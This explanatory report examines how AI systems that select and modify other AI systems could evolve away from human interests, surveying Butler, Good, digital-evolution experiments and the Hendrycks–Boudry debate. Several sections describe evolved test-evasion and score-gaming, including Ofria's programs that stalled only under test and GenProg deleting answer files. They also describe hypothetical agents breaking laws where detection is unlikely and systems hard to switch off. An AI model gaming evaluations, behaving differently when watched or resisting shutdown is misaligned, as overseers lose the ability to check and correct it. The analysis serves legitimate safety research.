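# AI systems that select and modify other AI systems: how their evolution could stop tracking human interests

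## What it means for AI systems to select and modify other AI systems

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly use AI systems to make the next ones, having them write code, run experiments, grade the results and produce training data. One AI system modifies another when it changes that system's code, data, tools or internal settings. It selects when it determines, alone or as part of an automatic procedure, which systems a company keeps, copies, deploys or builds on. The concern is that if AI systems do both, the traits that spread among them will be the ones that help a system get selected, whether or not those traits serve people.

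One round of development could run without anyone taking part. Suppose a company has a model that helps customers fix software. An AI agent (a model that can run programs and work through a task over many steps) reads a log of the model's failures and proposes adding 20,000 invented practice problems to its training. The company's computers train a new version on them. A second model then compares the old and new versions' answers to 1,000 test questions and picks the new version's answer 540 times. The company's software promotes any version that wins more than 520 comparisons, so the new version becomes the base for the next round and gets the next block of computing power. The old version goes into storage, and the agent starts reading failure logs again.

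That round contains four decisions:

1. Proposal: what to change. The agent made this one.
2. Evaluation: how good the result is. The second model made it.
3. Choice: which version to keep. The 520 threshold settled it, and a person once wrote the threshold.
4. Allocation: how much computing power and how many users each version gets. Here the same threshold settled it, though a company could separate the two, say by keeping ten versions in an archive and running only one.

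People can delegate some parts of selecting and modifying AI systems to AI and keep the rest, and it matters a good deal which parts they delegate. Proposing changes is the easiest part to delegate, since a bad proposal does little harm if someone competent still tests and rejects it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 research system in which coding agents rewrite their own program, divided the work roughly this way. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) reports that people supplied the first agent and its tools, the tests, the rule for picking parent agents, the archive and the sealed-off environment. The agents read their own test logs, proposed changes and edited their own code, but they did not alter the search loop around them.

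A manager who chooses between candidate AI systems, but knows nothing about them except a score from another model, has given up most of her real control over the choice. She can regain some of it by grading a sample herself. People can also keep control through hardware, because every copy needs hardware to run on, and whoever controls it can stop a version that has passed every automatic test. According to *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), people will control AI reproduction this way, at least at first, by deciding which systems get computing power and therefore which lines of descent grow. But people who control only the hardware still depend on evaluation to decide which versions to stop.

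### How a model leaves descendants

Most of what a modern AI model can do depends on its weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. To set the weights, a training program gives the model an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the difference, repeating this an enormous number of times. In later stages, a score for a whole answer often replaces the desired output. The score may come from a person, a program or another model, called an AI judge. Developers don't write the resulting behavior by hand, so they learn what a model is like largely by testing it.

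A trained model can pass on its traits in several ways. Someone can copy its weights, which produces an exact duplicate. Developers can fine-tune the copy by training it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, and most of the parent's behavior usually survives. They can also distill the model by training a new one on its answers, which passes on much of the parent's behavior without copying its weights. Deployment, the release of a model to users, multiplies the running copies and brings in revenue to pay for the next version and usage data to shape it. A lineage is a system together with the successors that inherit its weights, code, data or training recipe.

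Selection can spread a model without the model wanting to reproduce. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives the example of recommendation algorithms on streaming and social media platforms. A platform keeps and refines the algorithms that hold users' attention and discontinues the others, so the more addictive ones win out over time, even though the algorithms have no wishes.

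Whether copying of this sort amounts to evolution depends on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970 in *The Units of Selection*: individuals in a population differ, different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents resemble their offspring in how much they contribute to later generations. None of these conditions is specific to living things. Lewontin restated them in 1985 as variation, heredity and differential fitness, and called them both necessary and sufficient. *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a chapter on the philosophy of biology, treats his statement as a conditional: if all three conditions hold, we may expect evolution by natural selection.

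AI systems vary widely because rival companies build different ones and automated search produces many versions of each. Inheritance is exact when someone copies a model's weights, and looser when a company trains a new model from scratch and reuses only the code, data and recipe. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that developers already base new models on their most successful old ones, and that competitors imitate them. Versions also spread at different rates, since one may go to millions of users while another goes into storage. These differences count as selection only if they result from inherited traits. If a good model disappears because its maker lost a lawsuit unrelated to the model, that is luck, and its effects don't accumulate in any particular direction over generations.

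### A small advantage, compounded

Suppose two variants start with 100 units of computing power each. The first grows by a factor of 1.10 per development cycle and the second by 1.05. After 50 cycles the first has 100 × 1.10⁵⁰, or about 11,739 units, and the second has 100 × 1.05⁵⁰, or about 1,147. The first variant's share of the total is

1.10⁵⁰ / (1.10⁵⁰ + 1.05⁵⁰) ≈ 0.91.

The faster variant's share is 61 percent after 10 cycles, which might not alarm anyone, but 99 percent after 100. The slower variant never fails at anything and never shrinks, and by cycle 50 it has grown to more than eleven times its original size. The shares would be the same if total computing power were fixed, because they depend only on the ratio of the two growth factors.

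Human benefit can affect this calculation only through whatever makes one factor 1.10 and the other 1.05. If customers pay more for honest answers and the company spends the money on computing power, honesty may give a variant the higher factor. But if the slower variant lags because it stops to ask people for permission, the same process will remove that behavior.

If people notice the problem at cycle 50 and manage to swap the two growth factors, it takes another 50 cycles for the variants to become level again. People who still fully control allocation can move the computing power by hand without that wait, so controlling where resources go allows a faster repair than only influencing the growth rates.

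Real growth factors vary with circumstances, and mathematicians handle this with logarithms. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, describe a lineage in which a fraction *f* of the members takes action *a* and the rest take action *b*. In each generation chance makes one action succeed for everybody: *a* with probability *p*, *b* otherwise. Members who took the successful action leave *m* offspring and the others leave none, so the lineage multiplies by *mf* or by *m*(1 − *f*). Because growth compounds, the long-run winner is the lineage with the highest expected logarithm of that factor,

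log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*),

and this is greatest when *f* = *p*. With *p* at 0.7, a lineage whose members all take the likelier action does best for a while and then dies out the first time the other action succeeds. The lineage that splits 70 to 30 lasts. Selection here rewards a fit to the odds of the environment, whatever the environment happens to pay for.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) adds people to a model of this type, without assuming that AI systems reason about human welfare or decide to cooperate. Behavior that benefits people reduces how much an AI lineage is copied in the short term, but it may also make people better able to support AI systems. The lineage can therefore benefit in turn, and the model can be used to calculate by how much.

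### Breeding and natural selection

*Fast Phenotypic and Genetic Changes in Life History and Mortality*, a report on a decade of harvesting captive guppies by size, distinguishes artificial from natural selection by what the experimenter controls. Selection is artificial if the experimenter controls which individuals breed, and natural if the experimenter controls one feature of the environment and the environment determines which individuals breed. On this definition, natural selection can happen in a laboratory tank. By the same reasoning, it could happen in a company's data center if the company set a budget and a passing score for its AI systems and did not otherwise intervene.

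Not everyone draws a line between artificial and natural selection. The philosopher Robert Brandon, quoted in *The causes of COVID-19*, held that "artificial selection is just one type of natural selection". Darwin used breeding to build his case for natural selection, and Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández (2026), in *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection”*, argue that the comparison was a generalization from evidence and more than a teaching aid. For AI, the classification matters less than how the selection works. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), says that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. *The Selfish Machine?*, an earlier work by Boudry and Friederich, describes present AI development as domestication, which meets the minimal definition of natural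 selection but is carried out by people who can look ahead and select for docility if they like. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments where human control erodes.

Selective breeding produces the traits that the selection criterion rewards, which may differ from what the breeder wanted. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that developers select AI systems for usefulness to their users, which is the opposite of selecting for selfishness. But the same passage concedes that this process favors sycophancy, and a sycophantic system can please its users while harming them. Breeding cows for milk and sheep for wool did not make them better at escaping, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability.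 *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's account of the evolvable-AI paper by its own biologists, warns that this trait may make AI harder to control. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) adds that evaluators see only outward behavior, which limits their chances of catching a rare catastrophic failure.

### Who sets the criterion, and who can check it

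Three situations are worth keeping apart.

- People choose. AI systems may propose changes and run the tests, but a person who understands the results decides which version continues.
- AI chooses by criteria that people set and can check. The promotion rule in the software-support example belongs here as long as engineers can reread the judge's comparisons, rerun them and change the threshold.
- AI chooses by criteria that people neither set nor can check. One generation of models writes the tests, trains the judges and adjusts the pass marks for the next, and no person can say what the process now rewards.

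Many cases fall between the last two. People might write a criterion such as "prefer the more helpful answer" but have no way to find out what the judge is actually selecting for. This may well be the most likely route from selection that people can check to selection they cannot, because nobody has to approve the change. It can happen simply because answers get longer and engineers get busier. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) similarly argue that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings is useful, but that regulators cannot act on it without measurements showing which setting they face.

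The ability to check matters even when people wrote the criterion themselves, because they may have written it badly. Lo and Zhao extend their model to an agent that generates several variants of itself, scores them against an evaluation target and keeps the best. When the target is wrong, measured performance keeps improving but the real shortfall never disappears, and generating more variants only makes the agent reach the wrong behavior sooner. In their model, selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the population, but this may be slow. The result is a theorem about a simple model and doesn't measure how wrong the targets in real laboratories are.

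The concern that AI systems' evolution could stop tracking human interests is separate from worry about the speed of progress. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the AI systems that make the next improvements, could move very fast toward a goal people had chosen well, or drift slowly for years toward one nobody chose. The term has no settled definition. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press explainer, reports that some companies count any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others count only the fully autonomous kind. In the explainer, the computer scientist John Thickstun observes that people have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. Anthropic says its model Claude now leads 26 percent of its research and development on AI models, but still describes that work as under human supervision.

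The concern is also separate from the fear that a single rogue system has acquired its own aims and hides them. Hendrycks and colleagues class rogue AIs as an internal cause of catastrophe, and they place evolutionary pressure under competition, which they class as a structural cause. An investigator could examine every model in a population and find none with hidden aims, yet the population could still move away from what people want because of which models get copied. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that evolutionary pressure influences which AIs get copied even while people oversee development.

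The full claim is that automation moves the four decisions from people to AI systems, people then lose control over what the process favors, and dependence on the resulting systems makes that loss hard to reverse. Hendrycks and colleagues write that giving AIs influence over which other AIs spread and how they change would make people more dependent on AI and make AI evolution more independent of people, until it became "further unmoored from human interests".

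Each part could be true while the next is false. A company might automate all four decisions and still be able to stop the process, inspect it and restart it. It might lose track for a month of what its judges reward, then restore an older version and carry on. Going back becomes disruptive once customers, suppliers and the company's own engineers can't do their work without the current version. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* notes that, meanwhile, AI systems' dependence on the people who maintain and copy them may weaken or disappear. If it disappeared, copying AI systems would no longer require any human decision. This report calls that point decoupling.

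## 1863 to 2022: early warnings and self-copying programs

The idea that machines evolve, and that people might lose control of the process, appeared in print four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. The English writer Samuel Butler obtained Darwin's book soon after he arrived in New Zealand, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution. On 13 June 1863, The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, printed Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pseudonym Cellarius.

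Butler argued that people were building the creature that would succeed them as the dominant one on earth. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life with its own lines of descent, such as the one from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century to the pocket watch. He wrote that machines' "subservience to the use of man" had done for them what natural selection did for plants and animals. People therefore selected machines for their usefulness. They also handled the machines' reproduction, because machines needed someone to build, fuel and repair them.

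Butler expected machines eventually to rule people and keep them roughly as people keep horses and dogs. He thought it reasonable to suppose that "the machines will treat us kindly", because their existence would depend on ours. His comparison with domestic animals exposes a gap in this argument, since people depend on sheep and also eat them. Butler saw this, and replied that machines could not eat people and would need their labor. But dependence on a species is only a reason to keep enough of its members alive and working, and those members may still live badly. Butler's conjecture was not answered in a formal model until 2026, when *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* found that dependence favors helpful behavior only if people direct their support to the systems that help them.

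Butler also wavered on whether the dependence would last. He first wrote that the birth of new machines would "remain always in our hands". A few lines later he allowed that machines might develop reproductive organs, since people had an interest in giving them some. He also noted that machinery already helped to make machinery. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if readers thought this impossible, that proved their servitude had already begun.

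Much of the letter is comic, but Butler ends by asking whether people could still reverse the process. His answer proves less than he claimed, because people can depend on a tool and still control how it is made. In a society that cannot give up plows, for example, farmers and smiths may still decide which plows to make.

### Machines that design machines

Butler's machines improved only when people improved them. By the mid-twentieth century, mathematicians were considering machines that could improve themselves. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing, who expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control.

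The British mathematician I. J. Good (1962) described how that might happen in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Evolution had taken billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years involved human forms, so he expected the remaining steps to be mostly a matter of expense. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

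In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Quotations of the passage usually omit this condition, although any benefit to people depends on it.

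Good's argument is about modification. He described a succession of machines, each designing the next, but said little about who would compare the designs or decide which to build. He came close to this question once, in his 1962 essay, where he wrote that a selfish machine might not wish to design a much better replacement for itself, and that people could get around this by letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. But that would also remove a chance for people to compare the old machine with the new one and keep the old one.

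In a note to the same essay, Good suggested that people would tend to say a machine had made a judgment when its designers did not fully understand the logic of its decision. He then asked when a machine should reinforce itself, strengthening its own behavior without a person approving the result. He also wanted only one such machine to exist eventually, under United Nations control, because he feared that several would conflict with each other.

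### From one machine to a population

In *Artificial Life* (1991), Doyne Farmer, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and Alletta Belin, a lawyer, combined the reproduction that interested Butler with the self-design that interested Good. They predicted that within fifty to a hundred years people would create organisms that reproduced and evolved into something other than their original form, some of them existing only inside computers. They thought this was unavoidable because there was money to be made. Factories were already assembling Macintosh computers with almost no human labor, and computers were taking over more of the work of making microchips.

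Farmer and Belin compared a machine's blueprint to a genome. Cars "evolve" when engineers change the blueprints, so one species edits another's genome, and both may benefit. As machines became more intelligent, Farmer and Belin expected them to gain control of their own genomes and become "self-modifying, autonomous tools". Change would then be very fast, because a designer can write an improvement directly into the next generation, whereas biological evolution depends on chance mutations. They expected computers to match the raw power of the human brain by about 2025. They thought the software would be harder, since it required programs that could write other programs.

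Farmer and Belin took their example of lost control from *Fiasco*, a novel by Stanisław Lem. Two powers on one planet put defensive satellites into orbit. Each learns to jam the other's signals, so both give their satellites more autonomy. Because it is difficult to lift material into space, they also make the satellites reproduce themselves. Each step is a sensible response to the one before, but the satellites become an ecology of hostile machines that nobody on the planet can command. Farmer and Belin warned that people might agree to dismantle self-reproducing weapons and find that they no longer could.

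They concluded that people should act early, while they could still determine the "form and innate drives" of artificial organisms. But they were open to people creating successors. They thought artificial life could be humanity's most beautiful creation, and that rejecting it without deeper thought would be shallow. Someone who cares mainly about what happens to people could accept their account of how people lose control and still disagree about how much that matters. They also gave no reason why drives that people built in at the start would survive generations of competition.

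The philosopher Nick Bostrom centered his argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) on that competition. He imagined a future in which minds run on computers and can copy themselves quickly. In one scenario, minds profit by handing over more and more of their thinking to standard modules, until a rich and intricate economy contains nobody who is conscious. In another, consciousness survives, but play, art and friendship disappear because those who spend resources on them grow more slowly than those who only work. Either outcome could arise without a malfunction and without anyone wanting it.

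Bostrom suggested that play and art may have evolved because they displayed health or ability in ways that were hard to fake. Future minds might be able to prove their quality using fewer resources, in which case selection might no longer favor play and art. He also acknowledged that a group can lose share without shrinking, like the slower variant in the earlier example of compound growth, and that it may do well for a long time if its rivals respect its property.

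Where that protection fails, Bostrom thought people would have to change the incentives, for example by taxing activities they wanted less of and subsidizing ones they valued. But a country that stayed out would gain an advantage over those that joined, so he concluded that, under certain conditions, the only remedy was globally coordinated control. This would require what he called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, such as a democratic world government. His conclusion depends on competition being that fierce and on valued activities slowing growth. People would also have to entrust a great deal to one authority.

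### What populations of self-copying programs did

While Farmer and Belin were writing, the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a system in which computer programs could evolve. It first ran in 1990. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts by researchers including Ray, describes how it worked. Each program was short and included a routine for copying itself into another part of the computer's memory, where the copy would also begin to run. Ray made the copying slightly unreliable, so some offspring carried mutations. Programs needed processor time to copy themselves and memory to hold the copies, and both were limited. To keep the population going, the system killed the oldest programs and those that made the most errors.

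This was natural selection, since nobody scored the programs or gave them a goal. Shorter programs had an advantage because they took less time to copy. A program could become much shorter by losing its copying routine, and Ray's design still let it reproduce. Programs moved around in the code by searching for a matching pattern, which he called a template, and the match could be inside another program. A mutant without a copying routine could therefore become a parasite that copied itself by running its neighbor's routine.

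Programs whose templates no longer matched the parasites' then had an advantage, and later parasites evolved that got around this immunity. Hyper-parasites captured a parasite's processor and used it to copy themselves. Some programs cooperated by running part of the code of identical neighbors, and cheaters took over the processors that passed between these cooperators. Ray had expected to tinker, perhaps for years, before anything interesting happened, but Tierra produced a complex ecology the first time it ran without crashing. He had built the world and set its rules, but he had not chosen any of these strategies. Each program's success depended on what the others were doing, so a trait that worked well in one population could fail in the next.

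Ray could still switch Tierra off. Farmer and Belin describe a similar system called VENUS, in which resources flowed into the computer's memory at a steady rate that determined whether the programs lived in a "desert" or a "jungle". The programs ran in a specialized environment that kept them from reaching the computer's operating system. What evolved in such systems could surprise researchers, but they still controlled the hardware the programs needed.

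### Charles Ofria's test

The computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop a population of programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He was an early developer of Avida, a platform on which self-copying programs run faster if they perform certain computing tasks. Ofria was studying how programs cope with high mutation rates. A program could succeed by performing tasks, which made it copy faster, or by being robust to harmful mutations, and he wanted to see the effect of robustness alone.

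According to Lehman and colleagues, he paused the system whenever a mutation occurred and tested the mutant in an isolated environment. If it copied itself faster there than its parent had, the system eliminated it. Otherwise it stayed in the population. Copying rates should never have risen again, but after staying flat for a while, they started to climb.

Ofria eventually found that he had been giving the programs the same inputs in every test. The population had evolved to stop copying when those inputs appeared, so the programs seemed not to reproduce in the test, while in the main population they copied faster than their ancestors.

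Random mutation and selection were enough to produce fast programs that stalled in the test, without any knowledge or intent on the programs' part. Some mutations made a program faster. If the faster mutant was also fast in the test, it was eliminated at once. If it stalled on the test's inputs, it survived and outcopied its neighbors in the main population, where inputs varied. Although Ofria had intended the test as an outside measurement, it determined which programs survived. That made it part of their environment, like the supply of processor time, and the population adapted to both.

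He next gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment, so that programs could no longer distinguish the two. This helped, but copying rates kept rising because some programs evolved to perform the tasks that increased their speed only some of the time, at random. A program that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test without revealing its speed, and if it passed, it would still gain from the task half the time afterwards. Only a mutation triggered a test, so exact copies of a survivor could multiply without being tested.

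Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and eliminating, while it was running, any program that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. Programs could no longer gain by behaving differently in a test, because he was now measuring the same behavior that made them spread. A program that copied slowly to hide its speed also lost the advantage of being fast.

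Rainey (2023), an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Society, retells the case as a warning about AI systems that could replicate and mutate, but he leaves out the final fix, which let Ofria regain control. Ofria's conditions were very favorable, though, because the trait he cared about was a single number and he could pause the whole simulation at every mutation. Whether an AI model serves people is much harder to measure than how fast a program copies itself.

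The programs were also tiny. In one Avida experiment the founding program had 50 instructions, and Rainey calls such organisms "a far cry" from current AI systems. The programs mutated at random and did not design their offspring, so Ofria's case does not establish how a population would respond to a test if its members chose their own changes. Theorists modeled that possibility in 2026.

### When a program does the scoring

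Ofria used his test to remove programs, but researchers more often use tests to choose which programs to breed, and this too can produce results they didn't want. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software, evolves candidate repairs and gives more offspring to those that pass more tests. In one trial it had to fix a sorting program, and the tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed. In another trial, a candidate deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the scoring program then gave perfect marks to every candidate.

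After that deletion, the scores no longer distinguished good repairs from bad ones. The researchers found the problem by inspecting the programs, which were still plainly broken. According to Lehman and colleagues, better tests or bans on certain behavior eventually led to working repairs in all these cases. They chose their stories from 90 submissions as "greatest hits", so the collection shows that such failures happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

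Selection can also prevent the long-term improvement a breeder wants. In one experiment, researchers let a population evolve its own mutation rate, expecting better results. Most mutations do harm, so lineages that mutated less did better in the short run, and the population evolved to stop mutating and could no longer adapt.

Digital organisms sometimes kept helping others even when doing so reduced their own reproduction. In a system called Aevol, they could release a substance that helped their neighbors. Researchers first set a small reproductive penalty for releasing it, so that the ability evolved, and then raised the penalty. Most populations quickly lost the ability, but some kept it, even when the researchers repeated the second stage many times from the same starting point. In those populations, the genes for the substance often overlapped with genes for metabolism, so a mutation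 that removed the first usually also damaged the second. An AI system's deference to people might similarly persist under competition if removing it also damaged something the system needed to compete.

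## 2023 to 2026: does competition select AI systems against human interests?

The programs in Tierra and Avida copied themselves, whereas companies decide which AI models to copy. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argued that this may not keep people in charge, because companies under pressure from rivals will copy whatever keeps them competitive. He argued that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development as competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise shape it. He also argued that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior, except in circumstances that he thinks won't hold between AI systems and people. He therefore concluded that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

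Hendrycks calls a system "selfish" if it behaves in ways that spread its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs that other males fathered, which makes the mother ready to mate again sooner. By one estimate, this causes a quarter of cub deaths. An AI system that helps other AI systems but not people also counts as selfish, because similar systems share information. Hendrycks compares it to a worker bee that dies stinging an intruder and so helps to spread the genes it shares with the queen. He also counts a system as selfish if it automates a task and leaves someone without a job.

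This definition is so broad that the conclusion is less alarming than it sounds. A spreadsheet program that displaced bookkeepers would be selfish in this sense, but people would not have to fight it for control. Hendrycks's argument for catastrophe also requires that the systems be capable agents and that the traits that spread include deception, power-seeking and resistance to being switched off.

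### Why a less scrupulous system might spread

Hendrycks tells a fictional story to show how that could happen. Companies give AI agents goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, along with side-constraints, which are rules about what the agents may not do while pursuing those goals. Careful companies tell their agents not to break the law, while less careful ones tell them only not to get caught. An agent under the looser rule can do everything the other can, and occasionally something profitable but illegal as well, so it tends to perform better and other companies copy it.

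The profit from the looser rule depends on enforcement. Suppose that breaking the law on one job brings in an extra $200, and that the company pays a $1,000 fine if inspectors find out. Breaking the law is then profitable on average whenever the chance of detection is below 20 percent. A $5,000 fine lowers that threshold to 4 percent. Governments can therefore remove much of the advantage, but an agent that is good at judging the chance of detection will still break the law where inspectors rarely look.

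Other traits could spread in the same way. A system that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful. Or suppose a company has two AI systems, one that is easy to switch off and one that daily operations depend on so heavily that switching it off would halt the business. If the company later doubts both, it is more likely to keep the second, although nobody chose it for being hard to remove.

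In Hendrycks's story, people check the agents' work carefully at first. After months or years in which nothing needs correcting, they drop the checks to save money. They give the agents vaguer tasks, access to bank accounts, authority over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire. Once AI systems also run the development of new ones, people have less influence over the next generation. Systems might modify their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour. The systems least constrained by their original programmers would improve fastest and drift furthest from what those programmers intended. Because evolution depends on the number of generations rather than elapsed time, large changes could happen before anyone had studied the small ones.

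Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition is already eroding safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, surpassed typical human players within about two hours and could learn other games, but its decisions were much harder to explain. Large language models picked up abilities that their developers hadn't anticipated, and within days of ChatGPT's release users got it to explain how to build a bomb.

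This history shows developers accepting less transparency in return for better performance. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the argument, because AlphaZero was harder to understand than Deep Blue but no more deceptive and no harder to switch off.

### Why cooperation might not extend to people

Natural selection has also produced much cooperation. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that failed to feed, and people often help strangers at their own expense. Hendrycks considers several mechanisms that biologists and philosophers have proposed to explain such behavior, and argues that none would reliably protect people from AI systems.

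Reciprocity means helping those who are likely to return the favor, or helping to gain a reputation that leads others to help. It works only while each side has something to offer. Hendrycks notes that people often cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens, and he expects AI systems far more capable than people to gain little from dealing with us. But people who own the computers and decide which systems run on them have a great deal to offer, however slowly they think. Reciprocity would fail only after people had lost that control, so its failure can't explain how they lose it.

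Kin selection favors helping relatives, because relatives are likely to carry the same genes. Under Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping can spread when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the cost to the helper's own reproduction, *b* is the benefit to the relative's, and *r* measures how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is one half, so the benefit has to be more than twice the cost. Hendrycks observes that people are far more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and that this hasn't led people to treat cows well. Kin selection doesn't spread a language model's disposition to help people, because people don't carry copies of that disposition, even though the model carries a lot of human information from the writing it learned from.

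Groups of cooperators may also outcompete other groups. This would protect people only if groups that included them did better than groups made up entirely of AI systems, and Hendrycks doubts that mixed groups would do better once people had nothing to contribute. Competition between groups can make their members hostile to outsiders, as it does in chimpanzees, which cooperate within their own troop and viciously attack others.

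Hendrycks argues that the moral reasoning of more intelligent systems would protect people only if three things were true: reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people when AI systems apply them, and systems that know the truths act on them. If each had an independent 70 percent chance of being true, the chance of all three would be only 34 percent. He adds that familiar moral theories might not be safe if a very powerful system followed them. A system that set out to maximize total pleasure, for example, might replace people with digital minds that enjoy themselves more efficiently.

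### The remedies Hendrycks proposes

Hendrycks recommends using many safeguards at once, since each has weaknesses that others may cover. Developers can start with objectives, meaning what they reward a system for during training. To avoid committing a system to one moral theory, they could have it simulate a parliament in which each theory gets seats in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. Delegates who want to maximize pleasure might agree to leave people alive if the others promise that people will live well.

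But developers can reward only behavior that they can see. Volkswagen installed software that cut its cars' emissions during official tests but not on the road. Hendrycks also argues that human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, partly because aggressive people who restrain themselves when others are watching still have children.

Developers could therefore also inspect a system's internals, possibly using other AI systems, or add an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks harmful actions before the system takes them. Making a system honest would help, but an honest system can be mistaken. If selection favored systems that were too optimistic about their own plans, those systems could sincerely report that a dangerous plan was safe.

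Hendrycks's proposals for institutions include aviation-style regulation, treaties between countries, and an "AI Leviathan", named after Thomas Hobbes's image of the state. In the Leviathan, many AI systems, with people's help, would band together to restrain any system that seeks too much power. Hendrycks says this could allow AI systems to "domesticate other AIs". It would fail if one system became stronger than all the others combined, or if the members colluded against people. To prevent collusion, he wants the coalition to depend on people, but he expects selection to wear away any dependence that people build in artificially.

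He also advises against giving AI systems rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to decide which systems spread. And he urges companies and countries to cooperate to remove the competitive pressure. This last remedy follows most directly from his argument, because the first premise is much weaker without competition between developers. But it would require rivals to trust each other.

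### Breeding docile machines

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. In their reply to Hendrycks, they object that he uses "natural selection" in two senses. He uses a minimal definition, which also covers breeding by people, to establish that natural selection applies to AI. He then concludes that AI systems will be selfish, a trait that blind selection tends to produce in the wild.

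The difference matters. Dogs, for example, meet the minimal definition, but breeders have made many of them meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from reproducing.

An equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970, and which Hendrycks uses to show that Darwinian ideas extend beyond biology, makes the disagreement clearer. Let *z* be the value of some trait in an individual, *w* the number of copies or offspring the individual leaves, and *w̄* the population average of *w*. From one generation to the next, the average value of the trait changes by

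Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*) / *w̄*.

The covariance term measures selection, and is positive if individuals with more of the trait have more offspring. The other term measures how much offspring differ from their parents (Δ*z*), giving more weight to parents with more offspring.

Suppose half of a population of AI agents ask for permission before taking a risky action (*z* = 1) and half do not (*z* = 0). Companies make an average of 1.0 copies of each agent that asks and 1.2 of each agent that doesn't. Selection alone would reduce the share that asks from 50 percent to about 45.5 percent. But suppose developers also retrain the copies of agents that don't ask, and succeed with one in ten. This adds about 5.5 percentage points, so the share that asks rises slightly overall, from 50 to about 50.9 percent.

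Deliberate retraining can therefore outweigh selection if developers keep it up and it works. The equation holds regardless of who determines *w*, or why, so it applies to selective breeding as well as natural selection. Showing that AI systems evolve therefore does not show which of their traits will spread.

Hendrycks anticipated this objection in an appendix, arguing that people nominally in control often have to choose whatever keeps them competitive, and that most industrial AI development therefore amounts to natural selection. This is his best reply, because a breeder who would go bankrupt by breeding gentle dogs has little choice about which dogs to breed.

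Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can also reward safety. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, and commercial aviation has become much safer. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

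These cases show that competition does not always make technology more dangerous, but they offer limited reassurance about AI. Plane crashes are conspicuous, and investigators can usually find the cause, whereas a chatbot that flatters its users may do harm that neither they nor its developer notice. Much of the safety improvement in aviation and nuclear power also came from regulation, so the examples support Hendrycks's call for regulation too. Boudry and Friederich concede that general-purpose AI has more ways to fail than a reactor and that its developers understand it less well. They note that breeders worked for millennia without understanding genetics, and that crops such as potatoes sometimes turned poisonous as a result.

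The two philosophers also consider the objection that AI systems might understand how people are selecting them and hide their selfish motives. They find this close to circular, since a system must already be selfish to have selfish motives to hide. They also argue that the story would count as Darwinian only if selfishness built up over many generations without the developers noticing and selecting against it.

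Boudry and Friederich's charge of circularity holds against accounts in which AI systems scheme, but Charles Ofria's digital organisms got around his tests without having any motives. An AI lineage could likewise come to behave better in tests than in use simply because developers kept the versions that tested well. Ofria eventually noticed the problem and changed his method, which also supports Boudry and Friederich's point that selectors can respond.

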